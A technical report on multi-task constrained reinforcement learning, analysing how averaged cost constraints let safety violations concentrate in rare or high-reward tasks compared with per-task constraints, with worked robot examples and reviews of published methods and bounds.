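# Average versus per-task constraint satisfaction in multi-task constrained reinforcement learning

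## Constrained reinforcement learning across several tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase the numerical reward it collects. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for things the agent should avoid and limits how much cost it may accumulate. The meaning of this limit is fairly clear for a single task. When one agent trains on several tasks, the designer has to decide whether the limit applies to the average cost across tasks or to the cost on each task.

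Suppose a delivery robot runs the same control software in ten buildings, and its owner allows one collision per trip. The robot averages half a collision per trip in nine of the buildings and five in the tenth, which has narrow corridors. Its average across the ten buildings is 0.95, which is within the limit, even though its average in the tenth building is five times the limit. That building's figure is itself an average over trips, so the robot might hit something five times on every trip, or hit nothing on nine trips and fifty things on the next.

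The numbers in the example above are invented, but real training set-ups have the same structure. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements, using a library of 150,000 simulated indoor scenes. The training constraint set one limit for each type of safety cost and no limits for individual scenes. In tests, the average cumulative cost was 0.37 for picking up an object, 1.85 for finding one in another room, and 8.08 for finding one and fetching it.

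### Reward, cost and budget in one task

A task is one decision problem with its own start states, dynamics (how the world responds to each action), reward and cost. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each action in a given state. Running the policy from start to finish produces an episode, which for the robot is one trip. In *ActSafe*, a 2024 paper on safe exploration, the reward is the negative distance to the destination and each collision adds 1 to the cost.

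 The robot gains by getting closer to its destination and pays for each thing it hits on the way.

Over an episode the rewards and the costs each add up, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Averaging these totals over all the episodes that the policy might produce gives its expected reward and expected cost:

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

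A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximizing R(π) while keeping C(π) at or below a budget d. Some papers use the opposite sign convention. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, require a constraint value of at least zero, which is equivalent to a cost of at most zero after negating every entry. In this report, lower costs are always safer.

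The best policy in a CMDP is often randomized, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. Suppose a robot can take a short route with reward 10 and expected cost 3, or a long route with reward 4 and cost 0, and the budget is 1. If it always makes the same choice, it must take the long route, for a reward of 4. If it instead takes the short route with probability 1/3, its expected cost is exactly 1 and its expected reward is 6.

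### The multiplier

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to charge the agent for cost at a price. The price is the multiplier, λ, and the combined quantity is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between the policy and the price. While λ stays fixed, the agent learns by any ordinary reinforcement learning method to maximise reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm then measures the cost and moves the price by a small step η:

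$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

So λ rises when cost exceeds the budget, falls when cost is under it, and never drops below zero.

In the two-route example, the short route is worth 10 − 3λ and the long route is worth 4, so they tie at λ = 2. When λ is below 2, the robot takes the short route and exceeds the budget, so λ rises. When λ is above 2, the robot takes the long route and λ falls. λ therefore hovers around 2, and the robot's choices average out to the one-in-three mixture. At λ = 2 the Lagrangian equals 6 for either route, which is also the reward of the best mixture. This match between the Lagrangian and constrained problems is called a zero duality gap. It holds whenever some policy has cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition), and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the reason Lagrangian methods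 work.

Fixed penalty weights can be hard to choose. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested them on a navigation task in a video-game setting. With two behavioural requirements, they trained 49 agents, each with a different pair of penalty weights, and only two agents met both requirements and still navigated well. With three requirements, none of 343 agents did. Zhang and colleagues compared fixed penalties with an adjustable multiplier, and the multiplier gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that kept to the same cost limit.

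The update rule compares a measured cost with the budget. With several tasks there are several costs, and the designer must either combine them into one number or keep them separate, for instance with one multiplier per task.

### Three places to put the constraint

Number the tasks i and let p_i be the probability that the task distribution produces task i. Each task has its own expected reward R_i(π) and expected cost C_i(π). The objective is nearly always the average reward, Σ p_i R_i(π). The constraint can take three forms:

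| Constraint | Formula | The ten buildings, with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | $\sum_i p_i\,C_i(\pi)\le d$ | 0.95, so the robot complies |
| Per-task | $C_i(\pi)\le d_i$ for every $i$ | Nine buildings comply, the tenth does not |
| Worst-task | $\max_i C_i(\pi)\le d$ | 5, so the robot does not comply |

If every task has the same budget d, any policy that meets the per-task constraint also meets the averaged one. The proof is one line. Since each C_i(π) is at most d and the probabilities sum to one,

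$$\sum_i p_i\,C_i(\pi)\ \le\ \sum_i p_i\,d\ =\ d.$$

The converse fails, and the ten buildings are a counterexample.

Satisfying the constraint on every task guarantees satisfying the averaged constraint when all of these constraints share the same budget, but it may not when the budgets differ. Suppose a robot's owner allows three collisions per trip in a warehouse and 0.5 in a hospital, and the robot visits each equally often. A robot that uses up both allowances satisfies both task constraints, but it averages 1.75 collisions per trip and violates an averaged constraint with d = 1. The guarantee holds again if the averaged budget is the average of the task budgets.

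The per-task and worst-task constraints allow the same policies when the budgets are equal, because the largest of a set of numbers is at most d exactly when all of them are. With unequal budgets, they are still equivalent if the worst-task constraint requires the maximum excess, C_i(π) − d_i, to be at most zero. People use different algorithms for the two forms.

Ni and Kamgarpour divide earlier research on constrained meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, into methods that satisfy the constraints in expectation and methods that satisfy them uniformly across tasks. They put *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and Sel, 2024), whose bounds on constraint violation are averages over tasks, in the first group. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) belongs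 to the second. Its training problem sets a budget, plus a small tolerance, for every task in the family, and its plots show the maximum cost across tasks rather than the mean.

A per-task limit can also apply to reward. *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2024) maximises average reward subject to a floor and a ceiling on the reward in each task, because a policy that maximises the plain average may do very well in some tasks at the expense of others. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so if each step has a cost of 1 − r, a reward floor of ℓ_i is equivalent to a cost budget of 1/(1 − γ) − ℓ_i.

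### What the average runs over

Even the per-task constraint contains an average, since C_i(π) is a mean over the episodes of task i. A robot that makes nineteen clean trips through the tenth building and hits twenty things on the twentieth has an expected cost of 1 there, so it complies. Averaging can happen across tasks, across the episodes of a task, and across the steps of an episode, and a constraint can be strict at one of these levels and lax at another.

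Roy and colleagues express limits as rates, such as staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and estimate them by averaging over all the state-action pairs in a training batch, so longer episodes carry more weight. If a 900-step trip in one building never touches forbidden terrain and a 100-step trip in another spends five steps on it, the pooled rate is 0.5%, which meets a 1% limit, but the rate on the short trip is 5%. Discounting gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

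*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) replaces the expected cost with its conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. If that fraction is small enough, the constraint rules out the robot with nineteen clean trips and one terrible one. But it does not by itself ensure safety in the tenth building if episodes from all ten buildings are pooled and the tenth is rare.

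In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on multi-step tasks and tell each agent at the start how many tokens, tool calls or steps it may use. Because a limit on expected resource use can hide frequent individual violations, two of their training objectives limit the probability that an episode exceeds its allowance. They also set a separate limit for each size of allowance, since otherwise an agent could exceed tight allowances often and make up for it on generous ones. Within each allowance, though, the probability is still taken over all tasks, so tasks that rarely exceed the allowance can offset tasks that often do. If the permitted rate were 10%, a type of task that made up a tenth of the distribution could exceed its allowance every time.

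A constraint on every step can also leave a rare task unsafe. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object that a limit on expected cost lets the agent be unsafe in particular states, so they require safety at every state the agent visits. This requirement has to hold with high probability under the task distribution and the policy together. A task that occurs 1% of the time could therefore be unsafe on every episode and lower that probability by only one percentage point.

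| Work | Within an episode | Across episodes | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Discounted sum of costs | Mean | Pooled over scenes |
| Lamb and colleagues | Total spend against the allowance | Share that overspend | Pooled, separately for each allowance |
| Li and colleagues | Safe at every state | Probability of staying safe | Pooled |
| Xu and Zhu | Sum of costs | Mean | Separate limit for each task |

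### Whether the policy knows its task

Apart from the constraint, policies differ in whether they can use the task's identity. A task-aware policy is given the identity or can infer it, so it can behave differently in each task, while a task-blind policy behaves the same way in all of them.

Zeng and colleagues analyse a task-blind policy that maps states to actions, for tasks that share states and dynamics and differ only in reward. The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained receives an instruction and a short history of observations, from which it can infer a good deal about its surroundings. Li and colleagues' agent explicitly infers the task. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible task, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. Suppose a robot initially considers a slippery floor and a dry one equally likely, and that it skids with probability 0.8 on the slippery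 floor and 0.2 on the dry one. After one skid, its belief that the floor is slippery is 0.8. In practice, a neural network approximates this calculation. A policy of this kind starts each episode knowing little about its task and learns more as it goes, which is a problem if the dangerous part comes early.

Task awareness affects which constraints a policy can meet. Suppose the robot must turn left or right at the entrance. In nine buildings, the right-hand route is full of obstacles and has a cost of 3, while the left-hand route has zero cost. In the tenth building, the costs are reversed. A task-aware robot can turn the correct way everywhere and have zero cost. A task-blind robot that always turns left has an average cost of 0.3, which meets an averaged constraint with d = 1, but its cost in the tenth building is 3. No task-blind policy can meet the per-task constraint here, because it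 would have to turn left at most a third of the time to meet it in the tenth building and right at most a third of the time to meet it in the others.

If the robot may also stand still at no cost, a compliant policy exists again, but it stands still at least a third of the time. A policy that meets the constraint in every task is called uniformly safe, and theoretical work often has to assume that one exists. Ni and Kamgarpour assume the simultaneous Slater condition, under which one policy meets the constraint in every task with a positive margin. Their example is a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task. They need the assumption because a policy that is optimal for one task may break the constraint in another.

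An averaged constraint allows a robot to drive carefully in nine buildings and badly in the tenth, even if the robot knows which building it is in. Knowing the building makes this pattern easier to learn.

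## How an averaged constraint lets violations gather in a few tasks

With an averaged constraint, cost has a single price in all tasks. Writing out the Lagrangian with the task probabilities p_i gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\sum_i p_i\big(R_i(\pi)-\lambda\,C_i(\pi)\big)+\lambda d.$$

The budget d appears only in the last term, which does not depend on the policy. A task-aware policy can therefore maximise reward minus λ times cost separately in each task, and d does not affect the result. If λ is 2 and cutting a corner in the tenth building earns a reward of 3 for each expected collision, the robot cuts the corner, whether its cost in that building is otherwise 0 or 5.

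The same result follows from a swap between two tasks, without any multiplier. Say a robot works equally often in a warehouse and a hospital, and one more collision per trip would raise its reward by 5 in the warehouse and by 2 in the hospital. If it has one collision fewer in the hospital and one more in the warehouse, its average cost stays the same and its average reward rises by 1.5. A policy that could still be improved by such a swap is not optimal. At the optimum, then, the last unit of cost adds the same reward, λ, in every task where the policy could still add or remove cost. The tasks' costs can still differ widely, because the hospital's slack (the amount by which its cost falls below the budget) offsets the excess in the warehouse.

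The outcome also depends on how the designer scaled the rewards. If the reward is distance covered, cutting a corner gains more in a warehouse with long aisles than in a small clinic. Doubling all the rewards in one task does not change which unconstrained behaviour is best there, but it doubles the reward gained per collision, and the averaged constraint then allows more of the total cost to go to that task. According to Zeng and colleagues, a policy that is best on average may neglect some tasks when tasks conflict and their rewards differ greatly in size. Under an averaged cost constraint, such a policy can neglect safety in some tasks.

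### Ten tasks and a shortcut

Take ten equally likely tasks, each with a shortcut. If the policy takes the shortcut in task i with probability x_i, its expected cost in that task is x_i. The shortcut adds 10x_1 to the reward in task 1 and x_i to the reward in each of the other nine. With an averaged budget of 0.1, the problem is

$$\max_{0\le x_i\le 1}\ \tfrac{1}{10}\big(10x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{10}\big(x_1+\dots+x_{10}\big)\le 0.1.$$

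The constraint requires the ten probabilities to sum to at most 1. Taking the shortcut gains ten times as much in task 1 as in any other task, so the best policy always takes it in task 1 and never in the others. This policy has an average gain of 1.0 and an average cost of 0.1, but its cost in task 1 is 1, which is ten times the budget.

With multiplier λ, the shortcut has a net value of 10 − λ in task 1 and 1 − λ in every other task. For any λ between 1 and 10, it is therefore worth taking only in task 1, which is the constrained solution. The Lagrangian equals 1.0 throughout this range, the same as the best constrained gain, so there is no duality gap. The Lagrangian method solves the averaged problem correctly, and violations gather in task 1 because the constraint limits only their average.

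Training would also appear to converge properly to a designer who monitored only the average cost. Let λ start at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and let the policy adapt fully between updates. At first every shortcut earns more reward than it loses to the penalty, so the policy takes all ten. The average cost is 1, which is 0.9 over the budget, so each update adds 0.09 to λ. After twelve updates λ is 1.08, the penalty exceeds the reward from each of the nine ordinary shortcuts, and the policy drops them. The average cost is now exactly 0.1, so λ stops changing.

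The example is extreme because its gains are proportional to cost. With diminishing returns, the costs spread out more but remain unequal. Suppose an expected cost of c gives a reward of √c in nine tasks and 2√c in task 1. Total reward is highest when the marginal reward per unit of cost is equal across tasks, which happens when task 1 has four times the cost of each other task. With an average cost of 0.1, task 1 has a cost of about 0.31 and the others about 0.08, so task 1 has about three times the budgeted cost even though its shortcut is only twice as rewarding.

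A task-blind policy could not do this, because it would have to take the shortcut equally often in all ten tasks. Its costs can still differ greatly across tasks when the same behaviour has different effects in each, as with the robot that always turns left and hits the obstacles in one building.

### How much cost one task can have

When costs are never negative, the averaged budget puts some limit on how far violations can gather. Let A be the set of tasks whose cost is at least k times the budget, and let P(A) be their total probability. These tasks alone contribute at least P(A)·kd to the average, and the whole average is at most d, so

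$$P(A)\,k\,d\ \le\ \sum_i p_i\,C_i(\pi)\ \le\ d,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P(A)\le \frac1k.$$

By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of the tasks can reach ten times the budget, and in the shortcut example exactly a tenth do.

The inequality is weak for small violations. With k = 1.1, it allows up to 91% of tasks to have costs at least 1.1 times the limit. Suppose the limit is one collision per trip, and the robot averages 1.1 collisions per trip in nine of its ten buildings and 0.1 in the tenth. The average across buildings is exactly 1, which meets the constraint, but the robot exceeds the limit in nine buildings. An averaged constraint therefore permits mild violations in many tasks as well as severe ones in a few.

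For a single task with probability w, the same reasoning gives a cost of at most d/w, a bound that loosens as the task becomes rarer. With a budget of one collision per trip, a building that accounts for 10% of trips can average ten collisions per trip, one that accounts for 1% can average a hundred, and one that accounts for 0.1% can average a thousand, if trips are long enough to fit them in. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) argue that a limit on expected cost allows high-risk behaviour in situations that a self-driving car seldom meets, and that those can be the situations where a mistake is disastrous. To give rare situations the same attention as common ones, they limit the expected future cost from every state and action that the policy can reach.

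The probabilities in these bounds come from the training distribution. If the owner of the ten-task policy later uses it in task 1 half the time and splits the rest equally among the other tasks, the policy's average cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5 even though its behaviour has not changed. A policy that meets the budget in every task also meets it on average under any mix of those tasks.

Neither bound holds if costs can be negative. A designer might give credit for keeping a wide distance from people, or use a learned score that is below zero for harmless behaviour. With a budget of 1 again, if five tasks have a cost of −9 and the other five have a cost of 11, the average meets the budget. But half the tasks are at eleven times the budget, where Markov's inequality would allow at most one in eleven. The rare-task bound also fails, since nine tasks at −1 leave room for a tenth at 19 instead of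 10. In language-model training, very mild answers to some prompts can likewise offset harmful answers to others.

A weaker bound still holds if costs have a floor of −b. Adding b to every cost and to the budget makes all the costs non-negative and leaves the constraint unchanged, so a task with probability w can have a cost of at most (d + b)/w − b. For the ten buildings with b = 1 this gives 19, as above. Without a floor, the average constraint does not limit the cost of any one task.

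### Shrinking the averaged budget

An obvious fix is to tighten the averaged constraint. In the shortcut example, cutting the averaged budget tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, limits the sum of the ten probabilities to 0.1. The best policy puts all of this probability on task 1, which then has a cost of 0.1, so every task is within the original budget.

The average gain falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The other nine tasks still have zero cost, even though the policy could take each of their shortcuts a tenth of the time without exceeding 0.1 in any task. Per-task limits would allow this. Lowering the average limit reduces the cost in task 1 only by reducing the total cost allowed across all tasks, and the policy still incurs all of that total in task 1.

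A smaller cut to the averaged budget only partly fixes the violation. With an averaged budget of 0.05, task 1 has a cost of 0.5 and the average gain is 0.5. In this example, the cost in task 1 is always ten times the averaged budget, and the average gain falls as the budget does.

By the rare-task bound, cutting the averaged budget to w·d, where w is the probability of the rarest task, guarantees a cost of at most d in every task. With ten equally likely tasks, that budget is a tenth of d. Zhang and colleagues trained on a library of 150,000 scenes. If each scene were an equally likely task, guaranteeing at most one collision per trip in every scene this way would require an average of at most one collision per 150,000 trips.

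Such a budget would also be hard to check. If an episode either has a collision or does not, estimating the collision rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 900 episodes when the rate is 10%, 9,900 when it is 1%, and 15 million when it is one in 150,000. The multiplier's updates would depend on an average that is zero in nearly every batch.

### Tasks and costs that suit an average

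An averaged constraint does little harm when the tasks are similar enough that their costs stay close. If the costs of any two tasks differ by at most δ under the policies the agent might learn, each task's cost is at most the average plus δ. An averaged budget of d − δ then keeps every task within d. For ten nearly identical buildings whose collision rates never differ by more than 0.1, an averaged budget of 0.9 keeps each rate below 1.

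Suppose the ten shortcuts are worth the same, so the tasks differ only in their labels. A task-aware policy then gains exactly as much from always taking the shortcut in one task as from taking it a tenth of the time in all ten, and the averaged constraint does not favour the even split. If the returns diminish as the policy takes a shortcut more often, the even split is strictly better, even in the averaged problem.

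Some costs can fairly be pooled even when the tasks are very different. Say the robot's owner pays one electricity bill for all ten buildings, and each trip uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours in nine of them and 5 in the tenth. Ten trips, one per building, use 9.5 kilowatt-hours, and the bill would be the same if every trip used 0.95. Concentrating energy use in one building is then good, because the energy goes where it produces the most reward. A separate limit for each building would reduce the reward without lowering the bill. The same holds for money and for the tokens a company buys for a language-model agent to use across many jobs.

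If the robot runs on a battery, energy it saves in one building can't offset higher use in another. With a 2 kilowatt-hour battery, it stops halfway through its trip in the tenth building, however little it used in the others.

Collisions are hard to pool across buildings because they affect different people. Someone the robot hits in one building isn't helped by the absence of collisions in nine others. To decide whether to average a constraint, a designer can ask whether the person who bears the excess in one task also benefits from the savings in the others. The owner does in the case of electricity, since they pay the whole bill. A CMDP can have several constraints at once, so the designer can average energy use across buildings and still limit collisions in each one.

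### Measured costs in trained policies

The argument so far concerns optimal policies, but trained policies are rarely optimal. A direct test would train the same agent once under an averaged constraint and once under a separate limit for each task, match the two on average cost, and report the cost of every task. Each experiment below covers part of this test.

On a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, Zhou and colleagues' method had about a third as many collisions as Recovery RL, an earlier method that hands control to a second policy when danger is near. These figures pool all the scenarios, so they don't show whether the remaining collisions were spread evenly or came mostly from one kind of junction.

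The robot that Zhang and colleagues trained probably meets its cost limit on each of its three types of task, with costs of 0.37, 1.85 and 8.08. They set the limits at 20% of the cost that an earlier training method without a safety constraint had settled at, and they give separate training lengths for the task types, which suggests separate runs, each with its own limit. In tests the earlier method's costs were 7.08, 12.36 and 43.36. A fifth of each is 1.42, 2.47 and 8.67, so by this rough estimate the robot meets all three limits. If the three types were pooled, the limit would be about 4.2, a fifth of the earlier method's average cost. The robot averages about 3.4, so it would meet the pooled limit even though its cost on the hardest type is nearly twice that limit.

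Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object to averaging cost over starting states. A starting state that fixes the positions of the obstacles is almost a separate task.

In one simulation by Ma and colleagues, a car collects bonuses while avoiding obstacles, and at most 10% of its steps may be dangerous. A standard algorithm with a single multiplier met the limit on average, at 9.8%, but exceeded it in 47 of 100 test episodes. Ma and colleagues' method, which learns a separate multiplier for each state, exceeded it in 8 of 100. Its average was also lower, at 6.1%, so part of the improvement comes from being more careful overall. An episode can exceed the limit because of its starting state or by chance, and the episode counts don't separate the two.

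Their histograms of expected cost by state separate these effects better. In a second simulation, where an agent heads for buttons among moving obstacles, another single-multiplier algorithm produced a roughly symmetric distribution that peaked near the limit, so about half the states exceeded it. This resembles the mild, widespread kind of violation, with no small group of very high-cost states.

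Some violations are unavoidable under any policy. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, so it will collide with an obstacle 30 metres away. An averaged constraint offsets that violation with slack from other starting positions. High cost in one task is therefore weak evidence that the averaged constraint caused it, and a fair test has to compare the same tasks before and after constrained training.

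*SafeDojo* (2026) allows that comparison. It trains a robot arm to follow written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate, without touching an obstacle. The arm practises inside a learned video model that predicts the results of its movements. For each instruction, the algorithm samples 16 attempts, averages their predicted contact cost, and updates one multiplier against a budget of 0.2. The published results cover 16 tasks in four groups of four. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision for three tasks with many collisions, for one with few, and on average across all 16. The starting policy learned from collision-free demonstrations, and the action filter is a separate method that corrects a policy's movements as it runs.

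| Task | Starting policy | After constrained training | With an action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate pudding into the basket | 28% | 34% | 52% |
| Soup and cream cheese into the basket | 38% | 36% | 88% |
| Bowl from the cabinet to the plate | 24% | 58% | 66% |
| Bowl into the drawer | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 64% | 73% | 82% |

Collisions were already uneven across tasks before constrained training. The four worst tasks produced 48% of collision episodes under the starting policy, and the four worst after training produced 50%. That difference is too small to mean much, because the per-task collision rates move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests fifty episodes per task and a standard error of about seven points for the harder tasks. Most of the unevenness therefore comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

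The time the arm spent touching obstacles changed more, falling from 18.2 to 10.6 steps per episode on average over the 16 tasks. In the soup and cream cheese task it rose from 34.2 to 36.3, so that task's share of all contact went from 12% to 21%. The collisions there were avoidable, since the arm with the action filter was collision-free in 88% of episodes. It also completed the task without a collision in 40% of episodes, against 24% for the constrained policy. Ignoring collisions, the constrained policy completed the task more often, in 60% of episodes against 48%. An averaged constraint would encourage this trade of more collisions for more completions. However, the filter did much worse than the constrained policy on most other tasks and completed only 32% of episodes overall, against 65%.

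There are two reasons to doubt that the shared budget caused this. First, the policy that *SafeDojo* selected had a predicted cost of 0.101, only about half the budget. Second, before applying the multiplier, the training method rescales reward and cost within each group of 16 attempts to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the ten-task example, this would give the shortcut in task 1 the same value as every other shortcut, so training would no longer favour violations in task 1. A designer who wants to keep a single multiplier could use this kind of rescaling to make violations less concentrated, although training would then no longer solve the averaged problem exactly.

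*SafeDojo* also tests the trained policy with the obstacles moved further from the target and into the arm's path. The average collision-free rate barely changes, from 73% to 74%, but the rate rises from 34% to 82% in the pudding task and falls from 90% to 32% in a task of placing two mugs on two plates.

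## Safety guarantees averaged over a sequence of tasks

The robot arm in *SafeDojo* could not practise after the obstacles moved. When some practice is possible in each new setting, meta-reinforcement learning can prepare the agent beforehand. The agent trains on many tasks to find a starting policy from which it can learn a new, similar task with little further training.

Ni and Kamgarpour describe two phases of training. The agent first trains in simulation, where data is easy to collect and collisions harm nobody. It then faces a new task from the same distribution in the real world, where each episode takes more effort and risks harm. Learning that task from scratch would take a number of samples that grows with the number of states times the number of actions. After training on related tasks, the number grows instead with the complexity of the task distribution, which can be far smaller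 when the tasks are few or similar.

A common way to find the starting policy is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. Its inner level copies the starting policy once for each task and improves each copy with a few gradient steps on that task. Its outer level then changes the starting policy so that the improved copies do better on average.

Suppose a robot only has to learn its top speed, and the best speed is 1 metre per second in a hospital and 3 in a warehouse. A starting speed of 2 is equally close to both, so a short adjustment is enough in either. But in the hospital, the robot drives too fast until it has adjusted.

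Tasks may also arrive one at a time, as when the owner moves the robot from building to building. The theory for this case comes from online learning, in which a learner repeatedly makes a choice and then learns its loss. Because the next round can differ from all earlier ones, no learner can guarantee a small loss in every round. Theorists instead bound the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Dividing the regret by the number of rounds gives the average regret per round.

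In 2019, Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar applied this reasoning to meta-learning, treating each task as a round and the starting point as the choice made in that round. Khattar and colleagues built on their method and bounded the constraint violation in the same way as the loss of reward, so their safety guarantee is also an average over tasks.

### A constrained learner inside an online learner

In Khattar and colleagues' framework, T tasks arrive in sequence, and each is a CMDP with its own budget d_t. A constrained learner works inside each task, and an online learner works between tasks:

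1. The agent enters task t with a starting policy π_{t,0} and a learning rate α_t.
2. The constrained learner makes M updates. Before each one it estimates the policy's expected cost. If the cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the update raises reward. Otherwise the update lowers cost.
3. The constrained learner returns a policy π̂_t, which it picks at random from the policies it had at the reward-raising updates.
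4. The online learner estimates which states π̂_t visits and moves the starting policy a small step towards π̂_t, with more weight on the states that π̂_t visits often. It also adjusts the learning rate, and the next task begins.

The constrained learner is constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), a 2021 algorithm by Xu, Liang and Lan that uses no Lagrange multiplier. It checks the policy for each task against that task's own budget, so averaging across tasks occurs in the guarantee and in the choice of starting policy.

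Khattar and colleagues measure performance with two averages. The task-averaged optimality gap (TAOG) is the reward lost, compared with π*_t, the best policy for task t that meets its budget. The task-averaged constraint violation (TACV) is the cost above budget. With R_t and C_t for the expected reward and cost in task t, they are

$$\text{TAOG}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_t(\pi_t^*)-R_t(\hat\pi_t)\big),\qquad \text{TACV}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C_t(\hat\pi_t)-d_t\big).$$

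### How the bounds depend on similarity

The proof starts with a bound for one task. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and CRPO can evaluate its policies exactly, then

$$C_t(\hat\pi_t)-d_t\ \le\ b_t=\frac{2K_t}{\alpha_t M}+\frac{4\alpha_t|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3},\qquad K_t=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\pi_{t,0}\big)\Big].$$

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor. K_t measures how far the starting policy is from the best one, averaged over ν*_t, the distribution of states that the best policy visits. The distance D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies choose alike and grows as the starting policy gives less probability to the actions that the best policy takes. The same b_t also bounds the loss of reward.

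A larger learning rate shrinks the first term of b_t and increases the second. With the learning rate that minimizes b_t, the bound is √(32 K_t|S||A| / (M(1−γ)³)). To halve it, the agent needs four times as many updates M or a starting policy that reduces the distance K_t to a quarter.

If all tasks use the same learning rate, averaging b_t over them simply replaces K_t with its mean. The smallest mean that any single starting policy φ could have achieved in hindsight is Khattar and colleagues' measure of task similarity:

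$$D^{*2}=\min_{\phi}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\phi\big)\Big].$$

If the robot's whole task is one turn at the entrance, which should be left in nine buildings and right in the tenth, the best starting policy in hindsight turns left with probability 0.9. Its distance from the building's best policy is ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, in each of the nine buildings and ln 10, about 2.3, in the tenth, so the average, D*², is about 0.33. D*² would be 0 if the robot should turn left in all ten buildings, and about 0.69 if the buildings split evenly between left and right.

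The online learner does not know the best policies, so it works with the learned ones and with estimated state distributions. The main theorem bounds both averages in these conditions:

$$\text{TAOG},\ \text{TACV}\ \le\ O\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac{\hat D^{*2}+\mathcal{E}_T/T+1/\sqrt T}{M}}\Bigg).$$

The O notation omits constants that do not depend on M or T. The 1/√T term comes from having to learn the starting policy, ℰ_T is the total estimation error over the T tasks, and D̂*² is the similarity measure computed with the learned policies instead of the best ones.

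More tasks help only up to a point, because D̂*² does not shrink as tasks are added. If the hidden constants are one, the estimation error is zero and D̂*² is 0.3, going from 100 tasks to 10,000 lowers the bound by only 12%, while making four times as many updates per task halves it.

Khattar and colleagues also derive a bound for learning rates that change from task to task. The similarity term in this bound shrinks as T grows, which would mean that the average violation vanishes after enough tasks even if the tasks stay very different. The derivation seems to contain a mistake. They choose the learning rate by minimising a sum over all T tasks, but they count the term that penalises a large learning rate once instead of T times. With the missing terms restored, the similarity term no longer shrinks with T.

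### The task that is unlike the others

TACV averages C_t(π̂_t) − d_t with its sign, so slack in one task cancels excess in another, as it does under an averaged constraint.

The proof gives a stronger guarantee than the definition requires. It bounds each task's violation by a nonnegative b_t before averaging. A task with slack has zero excess, which is also at most b_t. The average excess therefore has the same bound as the average violation, even though slack in one task cannot offset excess in another.

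Even if the average excess over 100 tasks is at most 0.05, one task may be 5 above its budget while the other 99 comply. With budgets of 1, the same bound on TACV alone would let that task go 104 above its budget if episodes are long enough, because slack in the other 99 tasks would offset the additional excess.

The single-task bound also indicates which task this is likely to be. When the learning rate suits the average distance K̄, and b̄ is the average bound, some algebra gives

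$$b_t=\frac{\bar b}{2}\left(1+\frac{K_t}{\bar K}\right).$$

The bounds are loosest for tasks whose best policy is far from the starting policy. In the entrance example, the bound is about 0.66 times the average in each of the nine buildings and 4 times the average in the tenth. Violations can concentrate in any task whose best policy is unusual, whereas under a shared multiplier they concentrate in tasks where additional cost yields the most reward.

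Adding ninety more buildings where left is correct makes the tasks more similar, so D*² falls to 0.056 and the average bound falls by more than half. But the best starting policy now turns right only 1% of the time, and the bound for the one building where it should turn right is more than four times what it was. These are upper bounds, and the actual excess may be smaller, but an owner who saw only the average would conclude that safety had improved.

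The same proof can also give a guarantee for each task. The framework requires the starting policy to give every action at least some small probability ϱ in every state, since otherwise K_t could be infinite. K_t is then at most ln(1/ϱ) in any task, and a learning rate chosen for that worst case gives a bound that holds in every task. This bound does not improve when tasks are similar, although that improvement was the reason for learning a starting policy.

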